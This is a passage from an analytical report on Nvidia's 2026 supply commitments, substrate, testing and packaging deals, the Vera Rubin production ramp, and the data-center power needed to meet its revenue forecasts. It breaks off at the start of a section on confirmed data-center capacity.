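Between late April and late October 2026, Nvidia more than tripled its supply commitments, from $119 billion to $390 billion. These are purchases and capacity payments that it has agreed to but not yet made. Much of the money is for memory. Nvidia is also helping to pay for other companies' factories, mainly to get more substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts.

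### How the commitments grew

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2bn | |
| 26 April 2026 | $119bn | +$24bn |
| 26 July 2026 | $279bn | +$160bn |
| 25 October 2026 | $390bn | +$111bn |

In January, Nvidia believed it had secured enough inventory and capacity for "beyond the next several quarters", according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Six months later, it was buying years ahead, and its supply commitments had risen to $279 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributed the increase primarily to memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, linked it to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

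Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in October at $540 billion. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, also gave $390 billion for supply alone. The other $150 billion probably consists mostly of cloud services, data-center leases and investments, which made up the rest of Nvidia's commitments in July.

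The changes in the table understate how much Nvidia signed up for, because a commitment leaves the total once the supplier delivers and Nvidia pays. A rough correction is

new commitments ≈ change in the total + purchases during the quarter

In the quarter to late July, Nvidia's production costs were $24 billion and its inventory grew by $6 billion, so it bought about $30 billion of goods and services. It therefore made about $190 billion of new commitments in three months, roughly twice its revenue for the quarter. The same method gives about $140 billion for the quarter to late October, if inventory stayed level.

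Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers on 21 October, four days before that quarter ended. The disclosed payments total several billion dollars, so they explain little of the $111 billion increase. More memory contracts are a likelier explanation, and higher prices may have contributed. For example, if memory made up $150 billion of the July total and its price then rose by 20 percent, the total would grow by $30 billion without Nvidia getting any more memory. The commitments are therefore a poor measure of how many more GPUs Nvidia can build.

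### When the payments fall due

Nvidia gave this schedule for the $279 billion in July:

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to 31 January 2027) | $92bn |
| 2028 | $87bn |
| 2029 | $88bn |
| 2030 | $6bn |
| 2031 | $5bn |
| 2032 and later | $1bn |

The first two rows total $179 billion and roughly cover the period of the $1 trillion forecast. More than a third of the money in the table is for later years.

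The $92 billion is more than Nvidia needed for the products it expected to sell in those six months. Its October-quarter results and its forecast for the following quarter imply production costs of about $66 billion. The other $26 billion would go into inventory or pay for future capacity, which is consistent with Nvidia expecting to sell much more in fiscal 2028.

The July commitments covered 43 percent of Nvidia's projected production costs for fiscal 2028. Those costs would be about $204 billion if revenue grew 75 percent and gross margin were 72.5 percent, in line with Nvidia's forecasts. The gap isn't alarming, because Nvidia had six months to place more orders before the year began and added $111 billion to its total commitments in the first three of them. But the July commitments were too small to guarantee the parts for 2027.

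In June, at the end of a two-week visit to Taiwan, Huang told reporters that capacity was "tight all over the supply chain" and that Nvidia had doubled its own capacity for the second half of the year, according to Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026). He did not say which step in the supply chain the doubling referred to.

### How the agreements work

An ordinary purchase commitment is a promise to buy parts and pay when they arrive. It can last for years, at a fixed price or one that follows the market within limits. Nvidia can also reserve capacity, meaning a supplier keeps part of a factory for Nvidia's orders. Reservations often include a minimum payment that the customer owes even if it takes fewer parts.

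A prepayment gives the supplier money it can spend on a building or machines before it has made anything. Nvidia usually recovers the money by paying less for later deliveries, much like a loan repaid in installments. The prepayment also protects the supplier from bearing the whole loss if the orders never come. A customer can also buy equipment itself and keep ownership while the supplier runs it.

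Suppose that a substrate maker needs $1 billion for a new line. Nvidia prepays $600 million and agrees to take 20 million substrates at $100 each. It gets a credit of $30 on each one, so it pays another $70 on delivery, or $1.4 billion in total. If demand falls and Nvidia wants only 12 million, its loss on the other eight million depends on the contract:

| | Prepayment lost | Still to pay | Total |
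|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum purchase | $240m | none | $240m |
| Nvidia must pay for all 20 million | $240m | $560m | $800m |

Nvidia has not published most of these terms. Its commitments also exclude prepayments it has made, which it records as an asset. In this example, the $600 million would no longer count toward the total once Nvidia paid it. *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki page, cites Nvidia's filing for October 2025 as showing $3.5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements, compared with $95.2 billion of commitments three months later. Most of Nvidia's commitments are for purchases it will pay for much closer to when it sells the finished product.

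In April 2025, the US government restricted sales of the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it couldn't sell and parts it had agreed to buy. A charge equal to 10 percent of the October 2026 commitments would be $39 billion, half of Nvidia's operating income for that quarter. Nvidia could absorb that, but a fall in demand would reduce its income at the same time.

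Nvidia might also be able to delay deliveries or resell memory. The riskiest part of the July schedule is probably the $88 billion due in fiscal 2029, when new memory factories should be open. If memory is cheap by then but Nvidia's contracts hold it to high prices, it will pay more than competitors that waited to buy.

Nvidia can afford its commitments for now, as long as it keeps selling. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion in cash and securities, less than the $92 billion due by January, but its revenue for the six months to January should be about $246 billion. It also spent nearly $26 billion on dividends and share repurchases in the July quarter, which it could cut if it needed the money.

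### Why substrates are scarce

A substrate has a stiff core with thin layers of insulating film and copper wiring on both sides. For each layer, the manufacturer presses the film into place, drills tiny holes with a laser and plates the copper. It builds the layers on large panels, then cuts the panels into individual substrates. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the film, so a new substrate factory is useful only if the film supply grows too.

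AI chips use up this capacity quickly because their packages are large and need many layers of wiring. Suppose that a factory switches from a substrate with 14 layers, of which 36 fit on a panel, to one with 20 layers, of which 25 fit. If each layer takes the same machine time and has a 99 percent chance of success, the factory's output falls to

(25/36) × (14/20) × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.46

of what it was. The factory would need 2.2 times as much equipment to make as many substrates as before. These dimensions are invented, but the same thing happens to some degree whenever Nvidia moves to a larger package.

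In October, Wang (2026) reported in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that the supply of high-end substrates would fall short of demand in 2026 and that the gap would probably widen in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia can't ship a GPU without a substrate, even though substrates are cheap compared with the GPUs they carry.

The three substrate agreements in the October announcement aim to raise the capacity available to Nvidia to 2.5 times its current level within three years. 张, in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, gives the details:

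- Ibiden of Japan is to triple the capacity of its Ono plant with the help of a prepayment of several billion dollars. The new lines start up in the first quarter of 2028.
- Unimicron of Taiwan is to expand under a capacity reservation, starting in the second quarter of 2027 and reaching full output in mid-2028.
- Samsung Electro-Mechanics can supply more from its existing South Korean lines immediately. It also plans upgrades and new buildings at Sejong and Busan.

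An increase to 2.5 times over three years averages 36 percent a year, about half the revenue growth Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. That may still be enough, because Nvidia earns much more from a Rubin GPU than from a Blackwell GPU and so needs fewer additional GPUs for the same revenue growth. But if the target refers to panel area, larger packages will use up some of the increase.

Nvidia added Kinsus in November. According to Nvidia, new Kinsus lines in Taoyuan, Taiwan, will raise the capacity dedicated to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Nvidia also amended its agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics to improve production at existing factories, which is probably the quickest way to get more substrates. Wang reported in October that Nvidia was also in talks with the substrate makers AT&S in Austria, Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, and a Zhen Ding subsidiary in Taiwan.

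### Testing, optical parts and packaging

Large chips take a long time to test, so a shortage of testing machines can hold up GPUs that are otherwise finished. As part of its plan to double testing capacity in 2027, Nvidia is prepaying $1.1 billion to King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing company, for equipment and a new facility in the United States. Volume production there is due to start in April 2027, about six months after the announcement. Additional testing capacity in Singapore should reach volume production in February.

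The optical agreements cover connections between racks. Data usually travels between racks as light, and plug-in modules at each end convert it to and from electrical signals. Co-packaged optics saves power by putting small converters, called optical engines, in the same package as the network switch chip. SPIL plans to increase its production of optical engines for Nvidia 15-fold by mid-2027 and aims to double it again by the end of 2028, which would bring it to 30 times the 2026 level. The multiple is so large partly because the technology is new and production started small.

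Nvidia had already made an agreement with the American glass company Corning in May. Corning is to build three new plants in North Carolina and Texas, increasing its US production of optical connection products tenfold and its fiber production by more than half, according to I-Connect007's *NVIDIA, Corning Partner to Boost U.S. AI Manufacturing* (2026). Other optical parts are scarce too. In October, 张 reported that Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical components, had sold out through 2029.

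A shortage of optical engines would probably not stop Nvidia from selling NVL72 racks, because copper cables connect the GPUs inside them and customers can link racks with plug-in modules. But those modules also need lasers, and a customer building a cluster of many thousands of GPUs can't fully use the racks without a network.

Nvidia signed the first of its two packaging agreements with Amkor in July. It accounts for about half of the two agreements' combined value, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). It also includes a prepayment for US capacity, according to Hsiao's *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (2026). Amkor is also due to more than quadruple its production of interposer wafers in South Korea by the end of 2028. Nvidia is putting several billion dollars into SPIL's packaging lines in Taiwan.

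### Which agreements can raise output before the end of 2027

The deadline for packaging GPUs to be sold in 2027 is early November. The deadline for substrates and final testing is slightly later, because they come some weeks after packaging.

| Supplier and product | Timing | Effect on sales by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, existing substrate lines | Immediate | Yes |
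| Testing in Singapore | February 2027 | Yes |
| KYEC, testing in the US | April 2027 | Yes |
| SPIL, optical engines | 15-fold by mid-2027 | Yes, for networking |
| Unimicron, substrates | Q2 2027, full output mid-2028 | Some |
| Kinsus, substrates | Second half of 2027, full addition Q3 2028 | A little |
| Amkor, interposers in South Korea | Target for the end of 2028 | Uncertain |
| Corning, optical connections | No date | Uncertain |
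| Ibiden, substrates | From Q1 2028 | None |
| Amkor, packaging in Arizona | Early 2028 | None |
| SPIL, packaging in Taiwan | Increase by mid-2029 | Probably very little |

The two testing projects look most useful for 2027 because both should open early enough to run for most of the year, if the machines arrive on time. For substrates, Nvidia depends mainly on Samsung Electro-Mechanics and on how quickly Unimicron's new lines reach a good yield. Ibiden's large expansion will be too late.

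None of these agreements adds 3-nanometer wafers or memory. Nvidia's November announcement also named TSMC and the server maker Foxconn but gave no capacity increase for either. If wafers remain the tightest constraint on Rubin, the agreements will not raise output above what the wafer supply allows, but they can prevent a shortage of substrates or testers from reducing it further. Such a shortage is a real risk when Nvidia is trying to grow by 75 percent in a year.

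Unlike the other contracts, the memory contracts can help Nvidia without any new factory. If a memory maker sells Nvidia a larger share of what it already produces, Nvidia can build more GPUs in 2027, but less memory is left for other customers.

### Whether Nvidia's buying makes shortages worse for others

Martin argued in September that Nvidia was using its financial strength in ways that added to shortages across the industry. The opposing argument is that Nvidia's money pays for capacity that suppliers would not otherwise build. Both can be true of different parts, because

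change in supply for others = new capacity − Nvidia's additional purchases

The complaint is mostly right for memory in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers can add little capacity before the second half of 2027, so Nvidia's contracts mainly determine who gets the output of existing lines. But even if Nvidia had bought less, AMD or the cloud companies designing their own chips would probably have taken much of the high-bandwidth memory, and phone makers would still have been short.

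The memory due in fiscal 2029 better fits the opposing argument, because a memory maker with three years of orders from Nvidia can build a factory with less worry that it will sit underused. But the price increases of 2026 also gave these companies a strong reason to expand, so it is hard to know how much of the new capacity is due to Nvidia.

Substrate manufacturers expanded during the pandemic, then had idle lines when demand for PCs fell. Wang reports that they still worry about being left with unused capacity, so a prepayment from Nvidia is more likely to persuade them to expand. The Ibiden, Unimicron and Kinsus agreements are all for new production, so they need not reduce what other customers get, although new lines do compete for film and equipment. The immediate supply from Samsung Electro-Mechanics comes from existing lines, so it leaves less for other customers unless those lines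 were idle.

Companies that install Nvidia systems told Martin that some customers were waiting up to a year, but the wait was for Nvidia's own products, so it is weak evidence of Nvidia's effect on rivals. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, one of the installers, said some server makers quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two because it had taken the risk of building up stock. Nvidia takes a similar risk on a far larger scale by committing early to purchases from its suppliers, and companies that don't commit early wait longer.

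Wang says that AMD, Intel and Broadcom are also willing to share the risk of expanding substrate factories, and that the manufacturers want several large customers so that they don't depend on one. AMD has also invested in suppliers' capacity. This limits how much of the market's supply Nvidia can reserve for itself.

*Nvidia underwrites its own demand, and that may be harder to copy* (Liang, 2026) reports investor Gavin Baker's view that Huang's strategy has given Nvidia a formidable advantage over competitors. Baker is probably right about the scale, since few companies could commit $390 billion to suppliers. But a rival doesn't need to match that total to secure parts for its own, much smaller output. Small chip designers and electronics makers are worse off because they can't prepay for a factory and have to compete for whatever capacity large customers haven't reserved.

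## The start of Vera Rubin production, August to November 2026

When workers are learning to make a new machine, a factory can build fewer racks than before even if it has every part it needs. Nvidia's manufacturers faced this problem in 2026. Production shipments of Vera Rubin began in early August, and by 25 October Nvidia had sold about $20 billion of the new systems, as much as it had forecast. A month later the Japanese bank Nomura cut its estimate of the 2026 supply of Rubin chips by 19 percent.

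### Why a new generation slows the factories

Before a manufacturer can switch an assembly line to Vera Rubin, it needs new tools, new test programs and workers who know the new trays. The line builds nothing during the conversion and then runs slowly for a while. Suppose that the manufacturers have ten lines building 100 racks a week each, that a conversion stops a line for two weeks, and that the line runs at half speed for the next four. Each line then loses

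2 × 100 + 4 × 50 = 400 racks

and all ten lose 4,000, or four weeks of total output. (These numbers are invented.) The manufacturers can convert one line at a time so that output never drops sharply, but the total loss stays the same. They can also get the timing wrong. If they convert before the new parts arrive, lines sit idle. If they wait too long, new GPUs pile up while the lines turn out old racks.

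This loss has little effect on Nvidia's revenue. By the earlier estimates, Nvidia earns about $100,000 per Rubin GPU and $50,000 per Blackwell GPU, so a line making Rubin racks at half speed brings in as much as it did making Blackwell racks at full speed.

New racks also fail more tests. A Vera Rubin rack has 27 trays, counting the switch trays. If each tray has a 99 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is

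0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76

so technicians have to repair about a quarter of the racks before shipping them. At 99.9 percent per tray, they have to repair only 3 percent. Some faults appear only when the complete rack runs at full power, by which time it contains 72 expensive GPUs that nobody can use until the repair is done.

Vera Rubin racks draw about 50% more power than Blackwell Ultra racks and need liquid cooling. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) reports that the server maker Supermicro offers a 1.8-megawatt cooling unit with its racks. The unit can cool 8 to 10 Vera Rubin racks or 13 to 15 Blackwell Ultra racks.

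Nvidia was still changing the cooling design shortly before production. In June, DIGITIMES's *（獨家）NVIDIA AI伺服器架構散熱趨彈性 兩片式均熱片朝「可拆卸」方向設計* (2026) described a last-minute switch to a two-piece heat spreader that can be taken apart. The heat spreader is the metal part that carries heat from the chips to the liquid-cooled plate above them. It is cheap, but a late change means suppliers have to make and test a new version before anyone can finish a GPU.

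### How Grace Blackwell started

Grace Blackwell, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's older Grace CPU, had a difficult start in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia had to revise the GPU's design in mid-2024 because too few of the chips produced were usable. Early racks then overheated, leaked coolant and had faulty connections between GPUs, and their manufacturers were still fixing these problems in early 2025.

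Blackwell was hard to introduce because Nvidia had never sold a 72-GPU rack in volume, few of its customers had run liquid cooling on this scale, and the chips needed the new CoWoS-L packaging. By August 2025, about seven months after the end of Blackwell's first quarter on sale, the factories were making 1,000 racks a week, according to Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a machine-written summary of that month's call.

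On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia told investors that Rubin would be its third generation of rack-scale machine, with "a mature and full scale supply chain". The claim was reasonable because Vera Rubin keeps the basic rack design and its cable-free trays are easier to build.

But Nvidia replaced nearly all the chips at once. It listed six that TSMC was already making in August 2025, including the GPU, the CPU, the switch chip that links the GPUs and a network adapter. A rack can't ship if any of those four is late. The trays also have no cables, so their circuit boards carry more of the signals and are harder to make.

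### What Nvidia shipped by late October

In June 2026, server suppliers dismissed doubts about Vera Rubin. They expected to complete the changeover that quarter and raise output from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). Production shipments began about five weeks into the third quarter.

In Nvidia's results of 26 August, Huang called Vera Rubin "now in full production", while the list of highlights described the platform as "ramping into full production" (Nvidia, 2026). The second description is more accurate, since manufacturers were still starting up. Supermicro announced its first shipments only in late September. In November, ASUS planned to ship more racks in the fourth quarter but gave no number, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

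In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress forecast that Vera Rubin would account for about 20 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter ending in late October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* converted this share to $20 billion, and Shilov reported in November that Nvidia had sold that amount.

| | May–July 2026 | August–October 2026 |
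|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | | about $20bn |
| All other data-center sales | $89.0bn | about $87.6bn |
| Total data-center revenue | $89.0bn | $107.6bn |

Vera Rubin's share was therefore 18.6 percent, slightly under the forecast only because Nvidia sold more of everything else than it had expected.

Sales of data-center products other than Vera Rubin hardly fell, so Nvidia does not seem to have given up much Blackwell output to start Vera Rubin production. TSMC makes the main dies of the two generations on different lines, which helps Nvidia produce both at once. However, these sales also include networking equipment and separately sold CPUs, whose growth could hide a larger fall in Blackwell sales.

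### How many racks $20 billion represents

Nvidia has not published a rack count or a price. The earlier estimate of $100,000 per GPU, based on Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt, comes to $7.2 million per rack. At that price,

$20 billion / $7.2 million ≈ 2,800 racks

which is 200,000 GPUs. The $100,000 includes networking between racks and Groq-based chips, which some customers buy separately or not at all, so the price of the rack alone is probably lower.

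| Assumed revenue per rack | Basis | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6m | Blackwell's $50,000 per GPU | 5,600 | 400,000 |
| $5.8m | Nvidia's Vera Rubin figure, less a fifth for networking and other extras | 3,500 | 250,000 |
| $7.2m | Nvidia's Vera Rubin figure | 2,800 | 200,000 |
| $9.1m | Bernstein's upper estimate for 2027 | 2,200 | 160,000 |

The highest price comes from DIGITIMES's *HBM4價格翻3倍 NVIDIA Vera Rubin機櫃成本上看910萬美元* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein argued in June that earlier estimates of the rack's cost had used outdated memory prices. The DIGITIMES price is a forecast for 2027, so it is too high for racks sold in autumn 2026. The lowest price is too low because Rubin costs more than Blackwell. The number of racks is therefore likely to be about 2,800 to 3,500.

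That total averages 230 to 290 racks a week over the roughly 12 weeks from the first shipments to the end of the quarter, about a quarter of the rate Blackwell had reached in August 2025. The monthly average is 1,000 to 1,250, close to the "more than 1,000" a month that 박 reported in early December. Monthly output may have grown little by then, although 박's figure is only a minimum. Nvidia also records some sales before manufacturers finish the racks, so the racks may have left the factories later than the revenue suggests.

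### Whether it was Nvidia's fastest start

Nvidia says Vera Rubin had the fastest ramp of any product in its history. This is easy to believe in dollars, since Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first three months, but the number of GPUs looks similar. At $50,000 each, $11 billion is 220,000 Blackwell GPUs, compared with 200,000 to 250,000 for Rubin. These numbers are rough, and Rubin had slightly less time, but most of the improvement over Blackwell seems to come from Rubin's higher price.

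Nvidia had also built up a stockpile. Its inventory grew by $5.8 billion in the previous quarter, to $32 billion, an increase Kress attributed to the launch. If a Rubin GPU with its share of the rack costs Nvidia $25,000 to make, the increase would cover about 230,000 GPUs, or roughly as many as it sold by late October. Some of the stock was surely unfinished or meant for other products. Still, sales in Rubin's first quarter may reflect how early Nvidia started building more than how quickly its suppliers could replace what it sold.

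Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into service in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. This doesn't let Nvidia sell more GPUs, but it puts more of them to work:

racks waiting to enter service = racks arriving per month × months of setup

At 1,000 racks a month, cutting setup from two months to one leaves 1,000 fewer racks waiting and puts 72,000 more GPUs in use.

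The faster setup is also the best evidence that the early Vera Rubin racks had fewer faults than the early Grace Blackwell ones, since customers can't put a leaking rack into service quickly. The comparison calls for some caution, because the first racks go to the most experienced customers and get the most help from Nvidia's engineers. In August, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as running racks. 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* gives the same five names in November, though Nvidia presented them as examples and others may have had racks too.

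### Nomura's cut to its 2026 estimate

In late November, Nomura lowered its estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips in 2026 from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. Its estimate for NVL72 racks of all generations fell much less, from 62,000 to 60,000. Nomura expected some racks due in late 2026 to arrive in early 2027.

Reports differ on what the bank blamed:

| Report | Causes |
|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Low HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC, the difficulty of cooling denser systems |
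| 金融界 | HBM4, heat-spreading lids, circuit boards |
| 杨 | The pace of the changeover, tight supply of memory and other important parts |

EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) is the most useful account because it identifies a specific fault, the low yield of HBM4. 金融界's *野村证券下调英伟达Rubin系列2026年供应预测19%* (2026) is a short machine-written brief, but it also lists HBM4 first, and 杨's *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (2026) mentions memory too. HBM4 is therefore the most likely main cause. Cooling is a plausible second cause, since two of the reports cite it and Nvidia changed the heat spreader late.

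Nomura's estimate of 1.63 million chips is too high to be a count of Rubin GPUs sold in 2026. At $100,000 each, that many GPUs would bring in $163 billion. That is more than the roughly $20 billion of Vera Rubin that Nvidia had sold by late October plus the $130 billion it expected from all its products in the three months to 31 January. Nomura may be counting chips when they leave packaging, weeks or months before Nvidia sells them in a rack. It may also be counting each die as a chip, as Nvidia used to do, in which case the estimate would equal about 815,000 GPUs with two dies each.

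The rack estimate is a better guide to how much the delay matters. If all 2,000 missing racks are Vera Rubin, they are worth about $14 billion at $7.2 million each. Nvidia could still record some of that revenue in the same quarter, which includes January. 杨 attributes the cut to timing rather than a failure of the platform. Nomura raised its 2027 rack estimate at the same time, which supports this view.

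A delay of a few weeks at the end of 2026 also has little effect on the $1 trillion forecast, which runs through 2027. A lasting HBM4 problem would matter more, because Nvidia would start 2027 with a lower rate of production and have less time to make up the shortfall.

### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia plans to introduce Rubin Ultra in 2027, so its manufacturers may have to change over again while they are still increasing output of Vera Rubin. Nvidia originally planned to put 144 Rubin Ultra packages in a new rack called Kyber, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026). That is twice as many as in the present rack, Oberon.

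In July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the cables between trays. Nvidia had reportedly also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected to it.

Nvidia denied that Kyber was late. Taiwanese suppliers said the rumored delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang made that promise about a week later but did not address the Kyber reports. In Nvidia's November results, Kress said only that "our roadmap is on track". Her statement doesn't settle whether Kyber will arrive on time, because Rubin Ultra could arrive on time in the old rack.

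A delay to Kyber could even help Nvidia reach its $1 trillion forecast. Huang excluded Rubin Ultra from the total, but it will need some of the same wafers, memory and packaging as Rubin. If Nvidia delays Rubin Ultra, it can use those supplies for Rubin GPUs, which do count toward the total, and its manufacturers can keep their lines running. In the invented example above, a changeover reduced output by 4,000 racks, which would be worth about $29 billion at $7.2 million each.

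Customers who want Rubin Ultra might put off buying Rubin. As long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, other customers would probably take the Rubin racks. But if demand weakened in 2027, an uncertain date for the next rack would give buyers a reason to wait.

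## Power and data-center space through 2027

Even if Nvidia gets enough wafers and memory to build its GPUs, its customers can't run them without data centers that have power. By Nvidia's figures, $1 trillion of Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems would draw 25 to 40 gigawatts. Nvidia has started to help customers get sites, but its largest project, in Ohio, will not open until 2028.

### How a lack of power affects sales

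Nvidia can record a sale before the buyer has anywhere to run the racks. A customer whose data center is late can store the racks or ask for later delivery. If the customer stores them, Nvidia's revenue doesn't fall at first, but the customer has less reason to place its next order. If the customer asks for later delivery, Nvidia can offer the racks to someone else and loses little as long as other customers are waiting.

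Storing racks is expensive. On the August 2026 earnings call, Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of data center at about $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier, and Nvidia's part of it at $40 billion. If a customer writes off that hardware evenly over five years, three months in storage costs it

$40 billion × 0.25 / 5 = $2 billion

Customers whose data centers are behind schedule would usually rather delay their orders. A power shortage would show up first in delivery dates, which Nvidia doesn't publish.

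Indirect evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that racks were not piling up uninstalled. The largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into service in about a month, as Kerravala reported, so they must have had powered halls ready for the first racks. Kress's statement in August that Nvidia's hardware was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" is weaker evidence, because she was presumably talking about machines already installed.

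Customers also took longer to pay, and Nvidia's average collection time rose to 60 days in the quarter to late July. Kress attributed the rise to longer payment terms for large purchases that Nvidia was shipping over several quarters, though a customer with racks in storage would also want more time.

Kress said on the same call that large cloud companies were buying capacity from smaller providers to supplement what they were building themselves. This suggests a shortage of space, because a company with enough powered buildings would more likely buy the GPUs and run them itself. However, a company might also rent because it couldn't get the GPUs that the smaller provider had.

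### Converting the forecast into gigawatts

A customer with one gigawatt of power can't run two gigawatts of hardware, however many racks it buys. Nvidia can sell more to that customer only by fitting more valuable hardware into the same power supply. Huang told analysts that the perfect answer would be infinite computing per gigawatt, and that even $1 trillion in one gigawatt would be "a fantastic outcome". NVIDIA gave these figures for how far it has come:

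| Hardware | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Hopper | $18bn |
| Grace Blackwell | $25bn |
| Vera Rubin | $40bn |

For comparison, Huang guessed that a gigawatt of ordinary servers used to hold $3 billion to $5 billion of computing equipment.

If B is Blackwell revenue and R is Vera Rubin revenue, both in billions of dollars, the power they need in gigawatts is

P = B/25 + R/40

The $1 trillion would need 40 gigawatts if it were all Blackwell and 25 gigawatts if it were all Vera Rubin. The true figure is in between, because nearly everything Nvidia had sold toward the total by late October 2026 was Blackwell, and most of the rest should be Vera Rubin. For example, $550 billion of Blackwell and $450 billion of Vera Rubin would need 33 gigawatts, 22 for Blackwell and 11 for Vera Rubin.

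Nvidia's plans for the Ohio site provide a check on the $40 billion. According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August blog post, 4.25 gigawatts there could power about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion with each generation of hardware, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Each GPU would have 2.8 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 would have 204 kilowatts, which is in the middle of the range for a Vera Rubin rack.

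The match with the rack's own power suggests that Nvidia is counting only the electricity that reaches the computers, which the industry calls IT power. A site needs a larger supply. In its announcement of the Ohio project, NVIDIA (2026) said that at least 10 gigawatts of new generation would support 8 gigawatts of IT power. At that ratio, 33 gigawatts of hardware needs about 41 gigawatts of generation. Some of the difference goes to cooling, and some is probably spare capacity for generator outages.

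Customers still have to build less than the full 33 gigawatts. That figure includes power for everything Nvidia has sold since the start of 2025, much of which is already running, and for racks sold in the last weeks of 2027, which won't need power until 2028. Some new racks will also replace old ones. If an owner replaces a site's Hopper GPUs with Vera Rubin, Nvidia receives $40 billion per gigawatt and the site needs no new power connection, although the owner may have to rebuild the cooling.

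On the other hand, the $40 billion per gigawatt includes Groq-based chips, which Huang left out of the $1 trillion, and networking that some customers buy elsewhere. If Vera Rubin brings in $32 billion per gigawatt, a fifth less, the Rubin part of the example needs 14 gigawatts instead of 11.

### Why 2027 needs less new power than the revenue suggests

The same conversion gives the power that Nvidia's customers needed for the hardware they bought in 2026:

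| Quarter | Vera Rubin | All other data-center revenue | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | | $75bn | 3.0 GW |
| May–July 2026 | | $89bn | 3.6 GW |
| August–October 2026 | $20bn | $88bn | 4.0 GW |

The total for the nine months is 10.6 gigawatts. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January implies another 4 to 4.5 gigawatts, depending on how much of it is Vera Rubin, so the full year comes to about 15 gigawatts.

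Nvidia needs roughly $500 billion in 2027, at the top of the earlier estimate, to reach $1 trillion. Its own outlook is higher, at 75 percent growth, which would make total revenue about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. In August customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double, to about $850 billion. If data centers account for 93 percent of the revenue in the last two cases, as they did in the October quarter, the power needed is:

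| Data-center revenue in 2027 | All Vera Rubin | Three-quarters Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn (enough for $1 trillion) | 12.5 GW | 14.4 GW |
| $690bn (Nvidia's outlook) | 17.3 GW | 19.8 GW |
| $790bn (customers' forecasts in August) | 19.8 GW | 22.7 GW |

Each gigawatt of Vera Rubin brings Nvidia 60 percent more revenue than a gigawatt of Blackwell, so power limits the forecast much less than it first appears to. Nvidia could reach $1 trillion even if its customers opened no more powered space in 2027 than they needed for their 2026 purchases. Its outlook would require 15 to 30 percent more space than that, even though revenue would grow by 75 percent.

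This estimate depends heavily on the figure of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. At $32 billion, Nvidia's outlook with three-quarters Vera Rubin would need 23 gigawatts, 50% more than in 2026. Price increases would lower the power requirement. If Nvidia charges more for a rack because memory is expensive, its revenue per gigawatt rises without the customer getting more computing.

A power shortage can also help Nvidia against its competitors, since a customer that can't get more electricity will want the hardware that produces the most per megawatt. Kress said Vera Rubin delivers 30 times as much output per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra. That is surely a best case, but even a much smaller improvement would give customers a reason to replace old racks early.

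### Packaging output and confirmed data-center capacity

The earlier estimate for packaging in 2027 was about nine million GPUs. If all of them were Rubin, at 2.8 kilowatts each, they would need about 25 gigawatts, two-thirds more than in 2026. Nvidia is unlikely to make that many. Rubin also needs 3-nanometer wafers, which are scarce, and nine million GPUs at $100,000 each would bring in $900 billion, far above Nvidia's outlook. The estimate is still useful as an upper limit on how much hardware could arrive.

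The capacity that companies have publicly committed to falls well short of 25 gigawatts a year:

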